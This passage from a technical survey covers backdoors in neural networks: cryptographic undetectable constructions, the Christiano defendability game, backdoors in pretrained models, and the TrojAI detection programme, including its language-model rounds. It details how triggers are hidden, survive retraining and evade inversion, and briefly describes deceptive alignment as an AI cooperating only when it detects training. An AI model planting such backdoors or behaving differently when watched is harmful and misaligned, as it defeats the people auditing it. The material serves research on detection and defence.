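Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a simple version that uses no cryptography. The attacker divides the numbers in an input into n groups and secretly chooses "odd" or "even" for each group. An extra part of the network counts how many numbers in each group are zero or above. If every count is odd or even as chosen, the network gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise, it works normally. With three groups, one input in eight would match by accident, but with 100 groups the chance is 2^−100. The attacker can make any input match by changing the sign of at most one number per group.

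This backdoor is easy to steal, because anyone who examines the network can read the secret choices in it. Digital signatures solve this problem. A signature scheme has a private signing key, which its owner uses to sign any message, and a verification key, which can be public and lets anyone check a signature. Without the signing key, nobody can produce a valid signature for a new message in a feasible time, even after seeing many valid ones.

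The attacker builds the verification key into the network and keeps the signing key. The network splits every input into a message w, a requested output y and a candidate signature σ. If σ is a valid signature of w and y together, the network outputs y. Otherwise it outputs what the original network would have. Activate leaves w unchanged and fills in y and σ. For example, a 512-bit signature could fit in the lowest bits of 512 of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image, changing each by at most one level out of 255.

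An input carries this trigger exactly when it contains a valid signature of the rest of the input. A defender who has the weights can read the verification key and test any given image, but producing a triggered image requires forging a signature. The step-by-step search used by inversion methods gets no guidance, because an almost valid signature affects the output no more than a random string does. Copying the signature σ from a triggered image to a different image also fails, because σ is valid only for the first image's content.

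Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if secure signatures exist, an attacker can add such a backdoor to any model, and the backdoor will be black-box undetectable and non-replicable. They do not try to hide the signature checker from someone who reads the weights. A defender could therefore detect and remove the checker even though trigger inversion is infeasible.

Ordinary retraining would probably not remove the checker. On inputs without a valid signature, the checker is inactive and small changes to its weights don't affect the output, so the training algorithm would not adjust them. Goldwasser and colleagues show that an attacker can protect a whole network in a similar way by taking the majority vote of three copies. Changing a single weight can alter at most one copy's vote, so the majority stays the same. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts each weight according to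 the effect of a tiny change in that weight. Because these changes have no effect here, it leaves the network unchanged.

### A trigger hidden in random numbers

Goldwasser and colleagues also construct a backdoor that stays hidden from a defender who has every weight. It applies to Random Fourier Features, a method of training networks with one hidden layer. The hidden layer consists of random numbers that never change, and training only decides how much each of its outputs counts. The network computes

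h(x) = the sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)).

Here gᵢ is a random list of numbers, bᵢ is a random shift, and wᵢ is a trained weight. The expression ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ means multiplying gᵢ and x entry by entry and adding up the results.

An honest trainer draws the entries of gᵢ from a normal distribution. The attacker draws them so that ⟨gᵢ, bk⟩ is always very close to a half-integer, such as 0.5, 1.5 or −0.5. Adding bk to an input then shifts the phase of every cosine by almost exactly an odd number of half-turns, which reverses the cosine's sign.

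Suppose a network has two hidden units with trained weights 2 and 1, and an input gives the values 0.1 and 0.3 inside the inner brackets. The cosines are 0.81 and −0.31, so the weighted sum is 1.31 and the label is 1. If ⟨g₁, bk⟩ = 1.5 and ⟨g₂, bk⟩ = −0.5, adding the key changes the values to 1.6 and −0.2. The cosines become −0.81 and 0.31, the weighted sum becomes −1.31, and the label flips.

The attacker uses the correct training data and follows the training algorithm exactly, but tampers with the random numbers. The lists gᵢ fall into thin, evenly spaced layers along the secret direction bk and look like ordinary random numbers in the directions perpendicular to it. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that distinguishing these lists from untampered random numbers is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One such problem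 is to estimate the shortest distance between two grid points. If at least one of these problems is hard for quantum computers, the backdoor is white-box undetectable.

They describe a similar backdoor for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, units that leave positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Its secrecy depends on the difficulty of Sparse PCA, the problem of detecting that random data vary slightly more than expected along a hidden direction involving only a few coordinates.

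### What this means for inversion

The trigger for Random Fourier Features, F(x) = x + bk, adds the same pattern bk to every input. The sinusoid trigger has the same form, and Tao and colleagues designed their search, which adds and subtracts fixed amounts, for such triggers. Yet no efficient search can reliably recover bk. If one could, a defender could tell a backdoored network from a clean one by checking whether the products ⟨gᵢ, bk⟩ were close to half-integers, which the theorem rules out. A search might find some other small change that flips the network's answers, but then it would find such changes in clean networks practically as often.

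So even an exact definition of the trigger does not guarantee an efficient inversion method for every network. The signature backdoor, whose trigger differs for each image, supports the same conclusion.

This worst-case result leaves plenty of room for inversion in practice. It does not prevent a defender from recovering a sticker or a warp that an attacker planted by ordinary data poisoning. The result depends on unproved assumptions about which problems are hard. The white-box proofs cover only networks with one hidden layer of random weights, whereas ordinary training updates every layer, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor of this kind could survive such training. The theorems also describe how the difficulty grows with the size of the problem, which gives no guarantee for a network of a particular size.

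The two constructions also have complementary weaknesses. The signature checker is visible in the weights. The key for Random Fourier Features is easy to steal, because anyone who obtains one clean input and its triggered version can subtract the clean input from the triggered one and use the difference on any other input. Goldwasser and colleagues do not know whether a backdoor in a natural training method can be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

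### Smoothing the model at run time

A defender who cannot find the backdoor may still be able to disable it. For the attack on random numbers, a customer could supply the random numbers and demand a cryptographic proof that the trainer used them. This works if the customer is only renting computing power and can specify the training exactly, but it is much harder if the customer is also paying for the trainer's expertise.

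Goldwasser and colleagues therefore analyse a remedy for a finished network. Like SmoothInv, it averages the network's outputs over many noisy copies of the input. For a network h whose outputs lie between −1 and 1, let h̃ be the average under bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ. Then

|h̃(x) − h̃(x′)| ≤ 3.84 · ‖x − x′‖ / σ.

If a trigger changes the input by a distance of 1 and σ is 20, the averaged output moves by at most 0.19. This bound holds for any network, even one built maliciously. The defender needs to know a limit on the trigger's size but doesn't need a description of the trigger.

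Noise also reduces accuracy, because it hides details that the network uses. The average error grows by at most 2Lσ√d, where d is the number of entries in the input and L measures how quickly the correct answer can change as the input changes. This second bound requires the correct answer to vary smoothly and makes an assumption about how the inputs are distributed. Instead of relying on this bound, the defender can measure the smoothed network's accuracy on clean data.

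The guarantee requires a lot of noise for images. The 512-bit signature in the earlier example changes up to 512 values by one level each, a distance of at most 22.6. To guarantee that this changes the output by at most 0.2, the defender would need noise with a standard deviation of about 435 levels on a scale of only 256, which would obscure any photograph. In practice, far less noise would spoil such a signature, since one wrong bit makes it invalid. But Goldwasser and colleagues note that an attacker could add an error-correcting code, which repairs wrong bits, so the defender cannot rely on less noise being enough.

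Averaging also takes time. By the standard bound they use, the defender needs about 740 runs per input to be 95% sure of getting within 0.1 of the true average, and about 74,000 to get within 0.01.

The remedy still assumes a small trigger. An attacker who knows σ can choose a larger change, and some triggers from earlier sections, such as a turned road sign, look natural even though they are large by this measure.

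### A game with a random trigger

A defender who cannot find the trigger in advance might still recognise it when it appears in an input. Christiano and colleagues study this possibility as a game between an attacker and a defender, using functions that output 0 or 1.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from an agreed class.
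2. Chance picks the trigger, one input x\* drawn at random from D.
3. The attacker sees x\* and chooses a backdoored function f\* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x\*, but on no more than a share ε of inputs from D.
4. A coin toss decides what the defender receives: either f with a new random input, or f\* with x\*. The defender must say which.

The defender gets a full description of the function and can also run it on random inputs from D. A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, compared with 1/2 for guessing.

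The trigger in this game is a single input rather than a way of altering inputs, so it is more like a film review that happens to mention Ed Wood than a sticker that works on any road sign. The defender also has much less to do than in trigger inversion, because they only judge the input they are given and don't have to search for a trigger.

The order of the steps matters because the attacker must commit to f before seeing x\*. Christiano and colleagues show why with a class of functions that each output 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely inputs.

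Suppose first that the attacker sees x\* before choosing f. They let f be the function that answers 1 only on x\*, and f\* the function that answers 1 only on some other random input. The two functions disagree on x\*, as the rules require, and on just one other input. If the coin selects f, the defender sees a function with a randomly placed 1 and an unrelated random input. If it selects f\*, the defender sees the same kind of pair, so no method can do better than guessing. In effect, the attacker has started with a function that already had a backdoor at x\* and removed it.

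With the correct order, f is chosen, including the one input where it outputs 1, before x\* is drawn at random. In 1,023 cases out of 1,024, x\* is a different input, so f outputs 0 on it. The backdoored function must then output 1 on x\*, and only one function in the class does so. A defender who rejects whenever the function outputs 1 on the input they receive wins 99.9% of the time.

### How much a defender can achieve

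How well the defender can do in general depends on how flexible the class of functions is. The usual measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For example, the functions of one number that output 1 above some threshold and 0 below it have VC dimension 1. The threshold can be set to give a single input either label, but no threshold labels the smaller of two inputs 1 and the larger 0.

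For a defender with unlimited computing time, Christiano and colleagues prove that the best achievable confidence is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC · ε)),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor", for classes with a large VC dimension.

The upper limit comes from an attack that works when the class is flexible enough. Suppose the VC dimension is 100. The attacker takes 100 inputs that the class can label in every possible way, makes them equally likely, and chooses f to label them at random. One of these inputs is then picked at random as the trigger. The class contains a function that differs from f only on the trigger, and the attacker may use that function if ε is 0.01, because the trigger has a probability of 1%. The function's labels are as random as f's, so the defender can only guess.

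When ε is much smaller, the defender can use a learning algorithm. They run the function they received on random inputs, train a predictor on the results and use it to predict the output on the suspicious input. If the sample is small enough, it will probably contain no input on which f and f\* disagree, so the predictor learns to predict f's output. The defender repeats this with new samples, takes a majority vote and rejects the input if the vote differs from the function's output.

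For a VC dimension of 100 and ε = 0.0001, the product VC · ε is 0.01. If the constant were 1, the best confidence would be 99%. The proof that Christiano and colleagues sketch gives a guarantee with a less favourable constant. It uses samples of about 1/(5ε) = 2,000 inputs, and with enough votes the defender wins with probability at least

1 − 3 · 100/2,000 = 0.85.

With ε = 0.001, the samples would shrink to 200 inputs, and this bound would fall below zero and promise nothing better than guessing.

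These conditions are hard to meet for neural networks, whose VC dimension generally grows with the number of weights. For a network with millions of weights, the theorem is useful only if the backdoor changes the answer on far fewer than one in a million inputs.

### Defending in a realistic time

The learning algorithm behind the theorem takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also ask which classes a defender can protect in polynomial time, provided ε is small enough. Any class that an efficient algorithm can learn from random examples is also efficiently defendable, because the defender can use that algorithm in the voting method.

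The reverse does not hold, at least in a theoretical model where programs can consult a shared table of random answers. If all the functions in a class look random, nobody can learn one from examples, but any two disagree on about half of all inputs. The attacker therefore has no f\* that stays close to f, and the defender has nothing to detect.

Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient method can defend the class of all polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which combine bits by operations such as AND and OR. The proof assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the rewritten versions of two programs with the same behaviour. The attacker starts with an obfuscated circuit whose answers look random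 and replaces it with another that gives the opposite answer on x\*. Because the answers look random, the defender cannot tell that the one on x\* is wrong.

Neural networks can compute anything such circuits can, so the result also applies to them. In one way it is worse for the defender than the results on undetectable backdoors, because even a defender who has the trigger fails.

The result for decision trees is more hopeful. A decision tree reads one bit of the input at a time and follows the branch for that bit's value until it reaches a leaf, which holds the output, 0 or 1. When all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to count how many bits the tree read from the suspicious input, and reject the input if there were too many.

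Suppose f\* may differ from f on at most 2^−40 of the inputs, about one in a trillion. If f reaches its leaf for x\* after j questions and f\* after k, then at least 2^−(j+k) of all inputs share x\*'s answers to all those questions. The two trees disagree on all of these inputs, so j + k must be at least 40, and either j or k must be at least 20. But if f has 1,000 leaves, a random input has less than a 0.1% chance of reaching a leaf that deep, since each such leaf receives at most one input in 2^20. The long path therefore almost always belongs to f\*, and a defender who rejects any input that needs 20 or more questions wins about 99.9% of the time.

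This method takes no longer than running the tree once, so it is much faster than learning. Christiano and colleagues call it a mechanistic defence because it looks at how the function reaches its answer. The idea may be hard to extend, as they show with an example of a backdoored logical formula. At every gate, or single logical operation, in this formula, each possible combination of inputs occurs at least one time in eight, so the trigger produces nothing unusual at any gate.

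The random trigger is the game's weakest point as a model of real attacks. An attacker who chooses a trigger for convenience need not use a method that would have worked for a random one. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their motivating application. They treat backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system cooperates when it detects signs that it is in training and stops when those signs are missing. The inputs on which such a system misbehaves would not be chosen at random.

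### Undetectable backdoors in pretrained networks

Later research has tried to extend undetectability from special constructions to the networks people download. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) describes two such efforts. Ngo and colleagues (2025) adapted the signature backdoor to image classification. Kalavasis and colleagues used indistinguishability obfuscation to plant undetectable backdoors in arbitrary neural networks and in language models, although this kind of obfuscation is still impractical.

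Choudhary and colleagues start from an ordinary trained image classifier, which may be a convolutional network or a vision transformer. They add a faint pattern to some weights in its last layers and hide it under random noise. A small change to the input then activates the pattern.

A proof of undetectability needs a distribution of clean models to compare the backdoored model with. For Random Fourier Features, the distribution from which an honest trainer draws the random weights is known, but nobody can write down a corresponding distribution for the weights of a trained network. Choudhary and colleagues therefore construct one by adding the noise, but not the pattern, to the clean network. They prove that if the network separates its classes clearly enough, the noise changes none of its labels, so these reference models are as clean as the original. Distinguishing the backdoored network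 from the reference models is then at least as hard as Sparse PCA.

They argue that a sound detector must accept the reference models, because these behave exactly like a clean network, and will therefore accept backdoored ones too. This argument depends on requiring the detector to accept the reference models. Suppliers do not normally add noise to finished weights, so if the noise is noticeable, a cautious platform could reject every model that has it, though it would also reject some harmless ones. The theorem does not rule this out, because it does not compare backdoored networks with the ones that honest suppliers publish.

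Choudhary and colleagues combined three network designs with three datasets and measured how well Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN distinguished backdoored models from clean ones. The average score was 0.12 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, equivalent to being right about 56% of the time. On CIFAR-10 the trigger worked on more than 93% of images, and retraining on clean data sometimes weakened the attack, but not reliably.

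Accuracy on clean images fell by between 1.5 and about 8 percentage points. This drop is hard to reconcile with the theory, in which the reference models give the same labels as the original network. A defender who knew the original's accuracy could treat a drop of several points as evidence of tampering. The theorem describes what happens as layers become ever wider, so it may offer little protection against detection at the sizes tested.

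### Whether the hardness assumptions still hold

The results in this section depend on different assumptions, and some depend on none.

| Result | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Signature backdoor | One-way functions exist |
| Random Fourier Features backdoor | Quantum computers cannot efficiently solve certain problems on arbitrary lattices |
| Backdoors in ReLU networks and pretrained classifiers | Sparse PCA is hard |
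| No efficient defence for circuits | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |
| VC theorem, decision trees, limit on a smoothed network's output | No hardness assumption |

These questions have become more pressing in 2026, as AI systems have found new algorithms for several famous problems. One-way functions could not exist if P equalled NP, meaning that computers could efficiently solve every problem whose solutions they can efficiently check. In *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, Basu and Sabin (2026) reported on 28 November that whether P equals NP was still an open question and that no AI had publicly broken a widely used encryption algorithm, though there was speculation that AI companies were holding back results. A proof that P and NP differ would not establish that one-way functions exist, because these functions must be hard to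 reverse on typical inputs as well as in the worst case.

A related assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, was refuted in October. It held that 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, takes exponential time in the worst case. OpenAI and Anthropic both published refutations, and Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports that a simpler one followed within a month. This does not break the signature backdoor, because its proof requires only that forging a signature take more than polynomial time, and the new algorithms are faster than exponential but not polynomial. However, an attacker might need longer keys for the same security.

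On 30 November, Anthropic announced a quantum algorithm for module lattices, whose extra algebraic structure makes encryption faster. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) concludes that two widely used problems on such lattices, Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, no longer count as hard for quantum computers. The algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential.

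The best guide to the attack's reach is *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). At the sizes in current use, the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. Anthropic found no better quantum attack on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices, and no better attack by ordinary computers on systems that use either kind of lattice. CIRG adds that some of the other findings strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattices.

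It seems fairly clear that Anthropic's result does not undermine the proof for Random Fourier Features, though CIRG does not discuss backdoors. The proof assumes that no polynomial-time quantum algorithm solves the problems on every lattice, and a quasi-polynomial algorithm for a special family does not contradict that. The title of Anthropic's paper also mentions "integral lattices", so the result may extend somewhat beyond module lattices, but nothing in CIRG's account suggests that it covers the general case.

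*Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), a derivation that ChatGPT wrote under Smart's prompting, uses the October refutation to obtain attacks by ordinary computers on structured lattice problems. Under certain conditions, these attacks take slightly less than exponential time, but the document identifies no practical size at which they would beat existing methods. Their running time is also far from polynomial, so they do not affect the backdoor theorem.

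CIRG's assessment concerns lattice cryptography and gives no evidence for or against the hardness of Sparse PCA, on which the work on pretrained networks depends. The usual argument that Sparse PCA is hard starts from the planted clique problem, which is to find a hidden group of mutually connected points in a random network. Searching through small groups of points solves that problem in quasi-polynomial time, so the argument assumes only that no polynomial-time method exists. The resulting guarantee is weaker than the one signatures can offer.

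A scheme can also fail while the problem it relies on remains hard. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026) used AI agents to look for flaws in published cryptographic schemes and found eight that did not do what their designers had stated. The faults lay in how the designers had built on their assumptions, not in the assumptions themselves. Backdoors can fail in the same way. The step from Sparse PCA to a deep pretrained network involves noise, several layers and conditions on the original classifier, and a mistake in any of these could expose the backdoor even if nobody finds a faster algorithm for Sparse PCA.

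## Definition and detection in the US TrojAI programme

Most of the results so far come from researchers who tested their own methods on networks they had backdoored themselves. TrojAI was a much larger test, begun in 2020 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. Several research teams built detectors, while a separate test team, led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, built the models and scored the detectors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes the results. One of the teams, at Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts, developed K-Arm, EX-RAY, FeatureRE and UNICORN.

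### How the test worked

The programme ran in rounds, each with its own task. For each round, the test team trained a collection of models and planted Trojans in about half of them. It published some of these models, with labels, for the research teams to develop their detectors, and kept the rest on its own servers. A team could submit a detector roughly every 12 hours. The detector ran without internet access or human help and returned the probability that each hidden model had a Trojan. In total, the test team trained 19,264 models, from networks with a few small layers to language models with 9 billion parameters.

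Two scores summarise these probabilities. The AUC (area under the ROC curve) is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen Trojaned model a higher probability than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. Cross-entropy also accounts for confidence. It is the average, over all models, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the detector gave to the correct answer, so lower is better. Answering 50% every time scores 0.69, and the target in the early rounds was half that. A detector that gives a clean model a 90% probability of a Trojan scores 2.3 on that model, and one that gives it 99.9% scores 6.9.

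The programme first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, and teams spent much of their effort adjusting the probabilities their detectors output. In one image round, a team cut its cross-entropy from 0.35 to 0.26, while its AUC rose only from 0.959 to 0.966. The programme later made AUC the main score.

Neither score requires a detector to recover the trigger, so the results include no measure like ASR-Inv. A method that does not search for a trigger can rank first.

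### A definition without intent

Reese and colleagues define a Trojan as a backdoor that makes a network behave in a specific way when presented with a specific trigger. They note that a network that keeps getting one class wrong may have a Trojan or may just be badly trained. Adversarial examples cause a similar problem, so they distinguish the two by origin. An attacker trains a Trojan into a network, whereas people find adversarial examples in a network that is already trained.

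The definition includes neither training nor intent, but the final report's summary calls Trojans malicious and intentionally embedded, and IARPA's fact sheet *TrojAI* (2024) calls them "intentional, malicious attacks".

For scoring, the test team used a simpler rule that a model had a Trojan if the team had planted one. To keep ordinary mistakes from looking like Trojans, the team made the models as accurate and as resistant to adversarial examples as it reasonably could, but false alarms were still a major problem throughout. The team's records of which models had Trojans were also not always right, since some supposedly clean models in the March 2021 text round turned out to be poisoned.

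The definition is loose enough to cover every later domain, but what counted as a trigger, and as specific behaviour, changed a good deal.

| Domain | Trigger | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | Coloured polygon or photo filter | Wrong label |
| Object detection | Polygon, later with a texture | Missing, added, moved or mislabelled box around an object |
| Text classification and question answering | Characters, a word or a phrase | Wrong answer |
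| Reinforcement learning | Altered readings, or a pattern in the surroundings | Agent pursues what it should avoid |
| Cybersecurity | Chosen feature values or inserted bytes | Malware passes as harmless, or gets the wrong type |
| Large language models | A word or phrase | Fixed reply, later a change in the content of the reply |

The reinforcement learning rounds moved furthest from the trigger function F(x). In these rounds, a network controls an agent and learns from rewards. One task was to cross a grid with randomly placed squares of lava. The trigger was five lava squares in the shape of a cross, and the test team planted the Trojan by rewarding the agent for entering the lava once it had seen a cross. Because a cross can form by chance, the Trojan can activate without anyone editing the agent's view, as it can with a film review that already mentions Ed Wood.

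In another round the trigger was a pattern of colours on the walls. The agent could no longer see the pattern when it had to choose between two corridors, so it had to remember whether it had seen it. In a third round the trigger was the movement of other objects, which could flank a wheeled robot or follow it. Both triggers are part of a sequence of events, so a definition based on one input at a time would not cover them.

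### The triggers planted in images

For the early image rounds, the test team made artificial scenes by pasting a traffic sign onto a photograph of a street. The two main triggers were a coloured polygon, placed on the sign or in the background, and an Instagram-style filter. If the sign's position varies, a polygon on it moves too, so a single mask in fixed pixel positions describes that trigger only approximately.

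Much of the variety came from the conditions under which a trigger worked. Some triggers affected every class and others only one. Some polygons worked only in one part of the image, and some only in one colour. A model could contain up to four triggers, and two of them could map the same class to different labels. The team also put triggers on images where they were not supposed to work and kept the correct labels, so that the network would learn the condition as well as the polygon.

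The account of these rounds includes no blended overlays, sinusoids, warps, colour quantisation, generated patches or hidden strings. Filters were the only triggers that changed the whole image. The programme's image results therefore provide no evidence about most of the triggers that led researchers to look beyond the mask and pattern. Teams that studied warps, such as FeatureRE's, used their own networks.

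In the programme's September 2022 image round, detectors were more than 20 percentage points less accurate on Trojaned models that had no filter trigger. Polygons were therefore harder to detect than filters, which was unexpected because in the FeatureRE experiments K-Arm had missed every filter backdoor and done very well on patches. One likely reason is that many of the detectors in the September round did not search for a small patch. Some examined only the weights, and all the teams had 288 labelled models to learn from.

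### What inversion achieved

Reese and colleagues give results for 17 rounds and report that trigger inversion reached acceptable scores in more than half of the rounds. Each cell shows AUC, then cross-entropy. Purdue stands for the Purdue and Massachusetts team, Indiana for Indiana University Bloomington, and SRI for the research institute SRI International and its partners.

| Round | Purdue | Indiana | SRI |
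|---|---|---|---|
| Images, June 2020 | 0.91, 0.30 | – | – |
| Images, August 2020 | 0.91, 0.34 | 0.71, 6.19 | 0.88, 0.47 |
| Images, December 2020 | 0.92, 0.32 | 0.65, 1.54 | 0.91, 0.37 |
| Images, February 2021 | 0.90, 0.32 | 0.61, 1.35 | 0.93, 0.34 |
| Sentiment of texts, March 2021 | 0.94, 0.33 | 0.95, 0.31 | – |
| Sentiment of texts, April 2021 | 0.94, 0.26 | 0.79, 0.79 | – |
| Names in texts, May 2021 | 0.92, 0.30 | 0.83, 0.51 | – |
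| Question answering, September 2021 | 0.92, 0.31 | 0.84, 0.60 | – |
| All three text tasks, January 2022 | 0.92, 0.33 | 0.75, 0.59 | 0.85, 0.48 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96, 0.17 | – | – |
| Images, September 2022 | – | – | 0.86, 0.48 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93, 0.28 | – | – |
| Lava grid, July 2023 | – | – | 1.00, 0.11 |
| Random lava grid, August 2023 | – | – | 1.00, 0.06 |
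| Android malware, November 2023 | – | – | 0.99, 0.29 |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | – | – | 0.71, 0.65 |
| Language models, April 2024 | 1.00, 0.32 | – | 1.00, 0.28 |

The two scores can diverge widely. Indiana's result for August 2020 had an AUC of 0.71, which is better than guessing, but its cross-entropy of 6.19 was about nine times that of guessing. The detector must therefore have been very confident in many wrong answers.

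In the object detection round of August 2022, Purdue's detector compared pairs of one clean and one Trojaned model and rated the clean model as more likely to be Trojaned in about 1 pair in 25. Indiana's detector made this error in 1 pair in 4 in the text round of January 2022. Purdue's made it in about 1 pair in 12 in the same round, so the January models could be detected more reliably than Indiana's detector managed.

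Averages over a round also hide large differences between triggers. The test team analysed the 25 best submissions to the January round, whatever method they used. Leaving out models with one kind of phrase trigger, apparently from the name-finding task, the submissions classified 86% of models correctly. They classified only 32% of the models with that trigger correctly. A detector with a respectable AUC can therefore miss most models with one kind of trigger.

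The perfect scores are less relevant to inversion than they seem. SRI's method for the lava grids measures how much small changes in the agent's observations would affect its actions, and passes these figures to a classifier trained on known clean and Trojaned agents, without reconstructing a trigger. For the language models, SRI looked for text that the model had memorised to a suspicious degree, and Purdue searched for the attacker's intended reply instead of the trigger.

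The table also leaves out eight detection rounds that appear in the programme's list of datasets. Detectors of other kinds did well in some of them, such as the one on PDF malware. But in the Windows malware round of August 2024, the five best submissions had an average AUC of only 0.72, and in the language model round of October 2024, every detector scored below 0.6.

A detector that uses no definition of a trigger can perform about as well as inversion when it has enough examples to learn from. One method treated each model's weights as a long list of numbers and trained a simple classifier to separate clean models from Trojaned ones. It reached an AUC of 0.99 on the September 2022 image models, against 0.96 for the best other method in the comparison. On the February 2023 object detection models it scored 0.52, barely better than guessing, while Purdue's inversion method scored 0.93. That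 round mixed more datasets and network designs, which made it harder to learn what a typical clean model looks like.

### What the teams changed for each domain

Reese and colleagues conclude that a technique that works in one domain often fails in another, and that adapting techniques to each new domain took the teams a lot of work. The teams could keep the general idea of inversion, but they had to rebuild the set of allowed triggers and the method of searching it.

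In text, the first obstacle was that words are discrete, so a search cannot move gradually from one word to another as it can between pixel colours. PICCOLO, a Purdue method, replaces the unknown word with a probability for every word in the vocabulary, which the search can adjust gradually. It then takes the most probable words and checks whether the model reacts unusually strongly to any of them, rather than recovering the whole trigger. On 3,839 models from three rounds and two newer attacks, its AUC was around 0.9.

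Object detection made the search much larger, because a network proposes many boxes in each picture and a trigger can affect any of them. Older scanners needed about 50 hours per model, but the time limit was 10 minutes. Purdue's ODSCAN finished in a few hundred seconds by trying all the boxes briefly and then concentrating on the most promising ones. It also searched only for polygons, which helped because the test team had planted polygons, but would prevent it from finding a filter. ODSCAN was right on 94% of 594 models, compared with 61% for adapted image scanners.

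The two language model rounds show most clearly how useful such assumptions are. In the April 2024 round, the attacker's phrase produced a fixed reply, and the models had learned these replies so thoroughly in fine-tuning that they often produced the rest when given only the first word. Purdue's method, BAIT, exploits this by adding each word or word fragment in the vocabulary to the end of ordinary prompts and checking whether the model continues with nearly the same text every time. BAIT requires no knowledge of the trigger, but it works only if the reply is fixed.

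The test team then made the behaviour less predictable. In one example, the trigger was still a fixed phrase, but the model answered the user's question properly and then advertised an invented product related to it, composing new advertisements as needed. BAIT no longer had a single sentence to find. This probably explains much of the fall from an AUC of 1.00 in April to below 0.6 in October, though Reese and colleagues do not test this. The April figure is also based on only 12 hidden models.

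Network design had a less consistent effect. In many rounds, switching between well-known designs barely affected the better detectors. But in the September 2022 image round, Indiana's submissions were right about 95% of the time on a ResNet, 77% on a vision transformer and 67% on MobileNet, a small network designed for phones.

### Natural Trojans

The test team also looked for natural Trojans, the programme's term for natural backdoors. In older kinds of network, it identified candidate weaknesses and probed them with patch attacks. It ran a separate study on language models. Reese and colleagues report that models often develop such weaknesses by learning shortcuts. For example, if all the cows in the training pictures stand on grass, the network may rely on the grass to recognise cows.

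EX-RAY, from the Purdue team, tries to separate natural Trojans from planted ones. Suppose a scanner has found a pattern that turns images of class A into class B. EX-RAY first looks for the smallest set of neurons that accounts for the difference between the classes. Swapping the two classes' values at those neurons should swap the network's predictions. It then finds the neurons that account for the difference between A's images with and without the pattern. If the two sets overlap heavily, the pattern mostly adds ordinary features of class B, and EX-RAY classifies it as natural. The team reports that this improved the accuracy of three scanners, by 25% for Neural Cleanse.

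The method separates triggers by what they resemble, not by who put them there. An attacker could choose a trigger made of B's ordinary features, which EX-RAY might then dismiss. A network trained on clean data could also learn a shortcut that looks nothing like the class it leads to.

Natural Trojans cause a problem for the programme's definition whether or not it includes intent. Without intent, a clean model with an exploitable shortcut has a Trojan, and a detector that reports it is right, even though the scoring rule counts the report as a false alarm. If the definition requires intent, the defender has the same problem as with the cats in hats, because the weights do not show who chose the training pictures or why. The test team could avoid this problem because it knew which models it had poisoned, but someone who buys a model does not know whether it was poisoned.

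### The limits of inversion

Reese and colleagues write that inversion assumes a consistent trigger that is small in feature space, and that complex or adaptive triggers may not meet this condition. They also name two other difficult cases, models with several triggers for the same target label and triggers that look just like harmless patterns in the data. In the first case, a search that returns a single pattern may find only one of the triggers, or something in between, and the others could survive a repair based on that pattern. In the second, even a successful search would leave the defender unsure whether it had found a trigger or a harmless pattern.

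The remaining limit on inversion is the work it takes, since every suspect model needs its own search and careful tuning. A trained weight classifier needs only one quick calculation per model, but it doesn't produce a trigger as evidence. Members of the Indiana team therefore suggest using weights to select suspicious models and inversion to check them.

A trigger can also fit the definition and still escape detection. Members of the programme developed GRASP, an attack that changes how the network responds to inputs close to the triggered ones. The backdoor still works, but a typical search, which proceeds by gradual adjustments, no longer leads to the trigger.

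### Success within a round and beyond it

The hidden models in a round came from the same process as the published ones. In June 2020 the teams had 1,000 labelled examples to study. Later rounds offered far fewer, but the teams could still learn from them what sort of trigger to expect. A high AUC therefore means that a detector could find new instances of a familiar kind of Trojan, but a real defender may not know what kind to expect.

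The test team ran detectors from three image rounds (August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021) on the models from all three. Purdue's August detectors did well on August's models, generalised a little to December's and did poorly on February's. Several of its December detectors also worked on August's models, but no team's December detectors worked well on February's. Some of Purdue's February detectors did well on February's and August's models, and tolerably on December's.

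Reese and colleagues regard this as progress towards more general detectors, and in one sense it is. But Purdue's improvement was on earlier rounds, whose published models it had been able to study. Transfer from an earlier round to a later one, which is the direction that matters for an unknown trigger, was poor, even though all three rounds concerned image classification. The measure may explain part of this failure, because cross-entropy penalises a detector for poorly calibrated probabilities on the new models even if it still ranks them correctly.

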